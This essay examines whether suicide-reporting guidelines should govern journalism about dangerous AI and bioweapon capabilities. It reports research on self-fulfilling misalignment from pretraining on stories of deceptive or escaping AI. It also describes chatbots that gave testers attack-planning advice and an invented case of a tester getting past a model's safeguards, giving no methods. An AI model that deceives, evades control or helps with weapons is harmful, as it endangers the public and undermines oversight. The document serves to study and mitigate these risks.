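Warnings about AI have reached people who wanted to build it, a different audience from the vulnerable readers who worry suicide researchers and the malicious ones who worry biosecurity experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, has argued since the early 2000s that AI more capable than people could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

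Altman has first-hand knowledge of his own motives and of OpenAI's founding. But his tweet is weaker evidence than Zawahiri's private memo, because he was writing in public about a prominent critic of his company and may have enjoyed the irony.

Other evidence partly supports the claim. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organise. But one founder, Shane Legg, had already completed a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Yudkowsky's circle may have helped him find money, but he was already interested in the subject.

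A private email Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015 explains OpenAI's origins better than the tweet does. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit. Three months before sending it, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He seems to have believed the danger was real and concluded that he should help build the technology.

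Warnings about dangerous AI can give people a reason to build it, because the abilities that could make a system dangerous also make it valuable. A writer who persuades readers that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity also tells them that it could be worth a lot of money, or that whoever builds it first will matter a great deal. This effect is different from imitation, and it would be hard to prevent by leaving out details. It is less of a problem with mirror bacteria, since hardly anyone wants one and a warning gives most scientists no reason to make it.

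Nobody knows how many people such warnings discouraged from working on AI. Someone who reads Yudkowsky and decides not to work on AI doesn't found a company or post about it, so the known examples come mostly from people the warnings attracted. AI was improving quickly after 2012 for technical reasons, and Google and others would have invested in it anyway. Yudkowsky's warnings probably influenced who founded OpenAI and when, but Altman's remark isn't enough to show that they brought AGI closer overall.

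### Models trained on the warnings

Published warnings also become training data. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes news, fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or escape control. Some researchers suspect that training on many such descriptions makes a model more likely to behave that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the goals the developers intended.

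Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this directly. They pretrained a set of models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. This design is much stronger than any available for studying suicide news because the researchers controlled the text used to train each model.

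Adding more artificial documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about AI that behaved well reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. The differences shrank but did not disappear after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can influence how these models behave. It is weaker evidence about journalism, because the researchers wrote the documents for the experiment and chose how many to include. A single newspaper article is a tiny part of a commercial model's training text, and the experiment did not measure the effect of one. The largest commercial models also have far more than 6.9 billion parameters and go through much more post-training, which might weaken the effect further. Test scores may not predict how a model behaves in real use.

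Even if the effect is large in commercial models, developers seem better placed than writers to deal with it. The fall from 45 to 9 percent came from adding text, which a developer can do without asking anyone to stay silent. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment during pretraining as well as afterward. Developers choose their training data, and Anthropic already filters its own, according to the June card. If researchers stopped publishing examples of AI misbehaving, engineers would lose information they need to fix the misbehavior.

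## The reporting rules applied to dangerous AI and biology

The WHO publishes rules for reporting on suicide, but there seems to be nothing similar for reporting on dangerous AI models. A short search found no published proposal to apply suicide-reporting rules to AI or biology, and no guidelines for journalists on AI that discuss weapons, though either may exist. IREX's *Safety Considerations for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025), a guidance note for newsrooms, covers disinformation and the impersonation of journalists. The newsroom is a victim of the misuse in both cases, so the note does not address the risk that a newsroom's own story might help an attacker.

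Two other documents connect suicide with AI safety, but they concern what chatbots should answer. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, proposes that the AI industry develop shared safety guidance, starting with suicide. Under *AILuminate* (2025), a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, an answer may describe suicide or weapons of mass harm but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. The rules for reporting on suicide are stricter, because journalists should leave out a description of the method even when nothing in the story encourages its use.

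Journalists could adopt similar rules without new ethical principles. *Reporting on Suicide*, from RTDNA, an American association of broadcast journalists, describes suicide coverage as a balance between "truth and accuracy" and "accountability for consequences". A story about a biological weapon calls for the same balance, but the consequences may differ, so each suicide rule needs to be tested separately for such stories.

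### Six rules and their equivalents

| Rule for suicides or shootings | Evidence in its own field | Nearest equivalent for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Fairly good: suicides by a celebrity's method rise by about 30 percent after the news | Leave out the biological agent, the difficult step and any way past a safeguard |
| Limit prominence and repetition | Mixed: early studies found larger rises after bigger stories, but South Korean cases followed no clear pattern | Don't repeat a claim about a capability when there is nothing new to report |
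| Don't glorify anyone or confer fame | Weak: about one in seven mass shooters sought fame, but nobody has shown that withholding names prevents attacks | Leave out attackers' names, and superlatives about weapons or models |
| Avoid simple causes and inevitability | Very weak: researchers have not tested this rule separately | State what still stands in an attacker's way and what people can still decide |
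| Say where help is | Good for calls to a crisis line, weak for deaths | Say what defences exist and where to report a fault |
| Show people who coped | Good for suicidal thoughts, weak for deaths | Report safeguards that worked and attacks that failed |

The rule against describing the method carries over best, because a published detail could give an attacker knowledge they lack. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, describes how the chatbot planned an attack for him. At his request, the newspaper withheld the name of the pathogen and other specifics in case they inspired someone. This left out almost nothing that readers needed. But the article described several other chatbot suggestions in more detail than its argument required.

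This rule prevents readers from checking the claim. Companies told The New York Times that the conversations were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm, while some of the scientists thought parts were too dangerous to share. Readers who haven't seen the conversations can't tell who is right. The newspaper reduced this problem by showing the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity and reporting what they thought. Other newsrooms could do the same.

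It is often hard to say where a general fact becomes a dangerous detail. For example, Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it safe to mention that some companies that sell DNA do not screen their orders properly, but they consider a list of those companies a hazard. They also think people can safely discuss how well current AI models explain well-known biological weapons, but they are more cautious about discussing a model's ability to invent new ones.

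IASP's *Best Practices for Medico Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media* advises experts who must discuss a suicide method with a reporter not to raise it first, because the reporter may take that as a sign of its importance and put it at the top of the story. A scientist who has tested a chatbot could similarly start with what the company failed to prevent and mention its worst answer only in general terms.

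The rule on prominence is much harder to adopt. Prominent coverage could plausibly draw attackers' attention to biological weapons, since Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda noticed them because its enemy kept expressing concern about them. Samaritans' *Guidance for reporting suicides involving novel methods*, which covers the closest parallel to a new capability, advises against dramatic headlines, front-page stories and open comment sections. An editor who treated AI the same way would bury stories that legislators ought to see. For example, Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into people who asked ChatGPT about weapons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but did not report them to American law enforcement, and no US law required it to.

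A newspaper can report that gap in the law on its front page without putting the chatbot's answers in the headline. Similarly, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) has a headline about safeguards and quotes a proposal to let only legitimate scientists use the biological data most open to misuse. It also notes that such limits could slow scientific progress. The part of the rule worth keeping is the advice against repetition, because a fifth story about the same test score gives voters no new information but still reminds other people that the weapon exists.

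Withholding fame could matter for a hoaxer or a lone attacker, though hardly for a government with a secret programme. Leaving out a name usually takes little away from a story. The New York Times reports that police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of planning a poison attack for the Islamic State. According to an investigator, he had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. The article gives his age and profession but not his name, which readers don't need to understand the story.

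Weapons and AI models can become famous too. When an expert calls a model the most dangerous ever released, a would-be attacker learns which one to try. Any story that names a product does this to some degree, but leaving out the company's name would protect the company from criticism. Suicide reporting has no close equivalent to this conflict, because it seldom needs to hold a manufacturer to account. Reports should normally name the company, but they should not rank products by how much they help attackers.

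The advice against giving simple causes is of little use here, since people don't build biological weapons because they read that someone in similar circumstances did. The advice against making an outcome seem inevitable is more useful. SAVE objects to the word "epidemic" partly because it can make suicide seem inevitable. One of Altman's reasons for building AI was his belief that it could not be stopped. A reporter who writes that an attack is "only a matter of time" is also making a forecast that nobody can support.

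Such forecasts are easier to print when they are vague. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT appeared, news coverage shifted markedly toward warnings and more often mentioned "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining them. A story can be more specific without being more dangerous if it states who might do what, and what would still prevent them. However, an attacker could learn what to work on from a precise account of the remaining obstacle, so "materials and practical skill" is usually specific enough.

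Crisis lines have no obvious counterpart, because someone planning mass murder is not looking for help to stop. The readers who could use a contact to report to are those who find a fault, such as a student who gets an alarming answer from a chatbot and may post it online because they don't know whom to tell. Bakerlee and Alexanian offer a contact form for people worried about hazardous information and ask them not to describe the hazard in it. A Frontier Model Forum brief lists reporting, information sharing and support for defensive research among the ways AI developers can strengthen society's defences. A reporter who describes these defences has to rely mostly on the companies' own claims, and so risks printing an advertisement.

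Stories about successful safeguards are only loosely similar to stories about coping with suicidal thoughts. A suicidal reader may learn from a story of recovery that the crisis can pass, while a would-be attacker might learn from a story about a safeguard that an attempt would probably fail. An accurate account of Aum Shinrikyo's failures, for example, would have contradicted the warnings that impressed Zawahiri. Whether such accounts deter anyone is unknown. They can also reassure people too much when a safeguard is imperfect, as with the repaired DNA-screening software, which still missed a few dangerous designs. A detailed explanation of why a plot failed could also help the next group avoid the same mistake.

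### A news item before and after

Reporting on Suicide lists its advice in two columns, headed "Avoid" and "Instead", and the same layout works for an invented story about AI. Suppose a company called Larkfield releases a chatbot called Tern. Tern answered more written biology questions correctly than Larkfield's previous model, so the company rates it a high biological risk as a precaution. Nobody has tested whether it helps beginners in a laboratory. An outside tester got past its safeguards in March, and Larkfield has since fixed the fault. An expert tells the reporter that Tern is terrifying and that the law should require independent tests. Last year, police arrested a man who had asked an older chatbot for advice but not obtained anything dangerous.

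| First version | Revised version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "AI can now build killer viruses" | Headline: "AI firm releases 'high-risk' model without independent tests" | Nobody has shown that Tern can do this, and readers can do something about the missing tests |
| Tern can show anyone how to make a biological weapon, Larkfield admitted on Tuesday. | Larkfield said on Tuesday that Tern might help beginners with dangerous biology. It has no firm evidence that it does. | The company's doubt is part of the news |
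| Tern is best at a step that has defeated past attackers. (The story names the step.) | Tern beat the company's previous model on written questions. Nobody has tested whether it helps beginners in a laboratory. | An attacker could use the name of the step, while a voter needs to know the limits of the test |
| A tester got past Tern's safeguards with a simple request. (The story prints it.) | An outside tester got past Tern's safeguards in March. Larkfield has fixed the fault, and the tester has confirmed the repair. | Readers need to know that the safeguards failed, but not how |
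| "It's terrifying," said one expert. | One expert found the model "terrifying" and said the law should require independent tests. | The fear now comes with a proposal that readers can judge |
| A man who used an older chatbot was arrested last year. (The story gives his name and photograph.) | Police arrested a man last year who had asked an older chatbot for advice. He had not obtained anything dangerous. | The man gets no fame, and readers learn that he failed |
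| An attack is only a matter of time. | A weapon would still require materials and practical skill. Scientists who get a dangerous answer can report it privately to Larkfield. | The forecast had no support, and some readers can use the address |

The revised story is duller, and fewer people may read it. It is also more critical of Larkfield, because it makes clear that the company released its product without an independent test, while the first version makes the product sound extraordinarily powerful. Reporters can therefore be restrained about weapons and still criticize the company.

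Some of the hazard remains, because anyone who reads the revised story learns that Tern may help with dangerous biology. Only dropping the story would prevent that. The choice would also be harder if Larkfield had not fixed the fault. Security researchers often give a software maker a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a newspaper could do the same. Without a deadline, the company could delay the story by delaying the repair.

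### The case against borrowing the rules

A national story about a suicide almost certainly reaches vulnerable readers, but a story about a biological weapon may reach nobody who both wants to make one and could. The New York Times puts the number of biological attacks worldwide since 1970 at a few dozen, all fairly small. Millions of its readers vote, and some write laws. Given these numbers, withholding information from everyone to keep it from a handful of attackers seems to do more harm than good.

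Publicity can also lead companies to fix faults. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, gave The New York Times some of his conversations with chatbots. He and other scientists worried that articles about such conversations could help attackers, but they hoped public scrutiny would make companies improve their products. Google told the newspaper that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. This doesn't prove that the press caused the change, but companies probably respond to bad publicity.

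Scientists can sometimes warn the right people without publicity. In 2023 Esvelt used ChatGPT's instructions to prepare a box of unassembled biological parts, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House so that officials could see the problem. But private warnings only work if there is someone to warn. The New York Times reports that several leading biosecurity experts left the US government in 2025 and that nobody had replaced them by April 2026, although the White House said some of its staff still worked on biodefence. Private warnings can also leak. An expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues said it is very difficult to control how information spreads after giving it to a government.

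Some critics doubt that a lack of information is what stops attackers. The virologist Gustavo Palacios compares viruses to the finest clocks and asks whether an amateur could take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that scientific theory has rarely become a working biological weapon, and that a skilled searcher could find much or all of what chatbots provide. The 2025 laboratory trial partly supports this view, since novices with AI were no more likely than novices without it to complete all the core tasks. If skill and materials are the main barrier, a news story that mentions neither a recipe nor a supplier would make little difference.

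This is a good argument about beginners, but it doesn't cover people who already have the skill. Palacios himself worries about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of America's most secure laboratories, told The New York Times that some of the chatbots' practical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Someone with a laboratory and years of training might still lack an idea. Such people are far fewer than novices, and most would never consider an attack, but they could do the most with a specific detail.

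The argument that the information is already public has a similar weakness, because information can be available for a long time before anyone thinks to use it. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Charles Darwin had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace, although other naturalists could have worked it out from what they already knew. A journalist who expects someone else to publish a dangerous idea is probably right, but withholding it might allow enough time to prepare a defence. However, their example concerns original ideas, so it gives no reason to avoid mentioning anthrax, which would-be attackers have already heard of.

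They also accept the complaint that their cautious advice is bad for clear thinking ("Agreed, it's awful"), because it makes coordination harder and leaves newcomers unsure what is going on. Despite this caution, they consider most published tests of AI models fairly responsible, since these tests can lead developers to improve their safeguards and concern known dangers more than new ones.

AI companies can gain from both alarm and silence about the dangers of their products. Alarm makes a product seem powerful and may encourage regulation that smaller rivals struggle to meet, which is roughly what LeCun accused Anthropic of wanting. Silence protects a company from embarrassment and lawsuits. Relman did not tell The New York Times which chatbot had planned an attack for him, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He thought the safeguards the company added afterward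 were insufficient, but readers don't know which product it is, so they can't avoid it or ask the company about it. Newspapers have interests too, and the Times disclosed in the same article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

It would therefore matter who wrote any guidelines. *Media Guidelines on the Reporting of Suicide*, which compares nine sets from different countries, finds that they give similar advice but differ in how much media professionals helped to develop them. The other contributors to suicide guidelines are mostly doctors and charities, who don't profit when a newspaper leaves something out. AI developers would profit from such omissions. They know which details are dangerous, so editors should ask for their advice, but a developer with the power to veto details might also use it to hide a failure.

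The main reply to all these objections is that a single imitator could do far more harm than any celebrity suicide. In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, the average celebrity suicide is followed by about 130 additional deaths. A story about a biological weapon would lead to the same expected number of deaths if it raised the chance of an attack that killed a million people by 1 in 7,700. No editor could rule out so small an increase by pointing to the small number of potential attackers.

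But the benefits are multiplied in the same way. If a story helped pass a law that reduced the chance of such an attack by 1 in 1,000, it would save 1,000 lives on average. The size of the possible disaster is therefore a reason to remove any detail that could help an attacker and that no voter needs, since removing it loses almost none of the benefit, but it isn't a reason to prefer silence to publicity. By the same reasoning, keeping the whole subject off the front page is a mistake unless the story has nothing new to report.

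### Why nobody could measure the effect

Arguments about tiny changes in probability are hard to settle with data. Suppose researchers know exactly how often attacks happen without news coverage and want to test whether coverage raises the rate by 30 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise that large.

The square root of a random count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever the average count, which makes the calculation simple. Let λ be the number of attacks expected without coverage. A 30 percent rise increases the square root from √λ to √(1.3λ), a difference of 0.140√λ. A 5 percent false-alarm rate requires 1.645 standard deviations, and an 80 percent chance of detection requires another 0.842. The difference therefore has to be at least

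(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 = 1.243

If there is one attack a decade, researchers would need about 90 years of data to detect a doubling of the rate, and nearly 800 years to detect a 30 percent increase.

Even if researchers included small attacks, it would take around 110 years for 79 to occur, assuming "a few dozen" since 1970 means 40, or about 0.7 a year. Researchers also wouldn't know the ordinary rate. If they had to estimate it from an equally long period without coverage, they would need about 157 expected attacks in each period. At one attack a decade, the two periods would total more than 3,000 years, and the world would have to stay otherwise unchanged throughout.

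Attempts are more common than attacks, but they are difficult to identify. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists it blocked in 2026 were doing legitimate research. An outside researcher who counts blocked accounts will be no better able to tell attempts from legitimate research.

AI companies could still learn something from the requests their models receive. If safety filters flag suspicious requests from 100 different people on an ordinary day, a 30 percent rise after a news story would be detectable within a day. But many of the extra requests would come from students and reporters checking whether the story was true, just as worried people reported harmless powder during the anthrax scares. It would be more useful to compare stories that print details with stories about the same capability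 that leave them out. If people copied a printed detail into their requests, the company could identify those requests and count how many of the people then asked for further help. Only the companies have these records, so outsiders would need access to check the result.

An experiment could separately test whether a draft article makes a harmful task easier. Researchers could give one group of biologists the draft and ordinary public sources, give another group only the public sources, and compare the two groups' plans for a harmless stand-in task. Editors could then remove whatever helped the first group. The experiment would not show whether reading the article made anyone want to attack.
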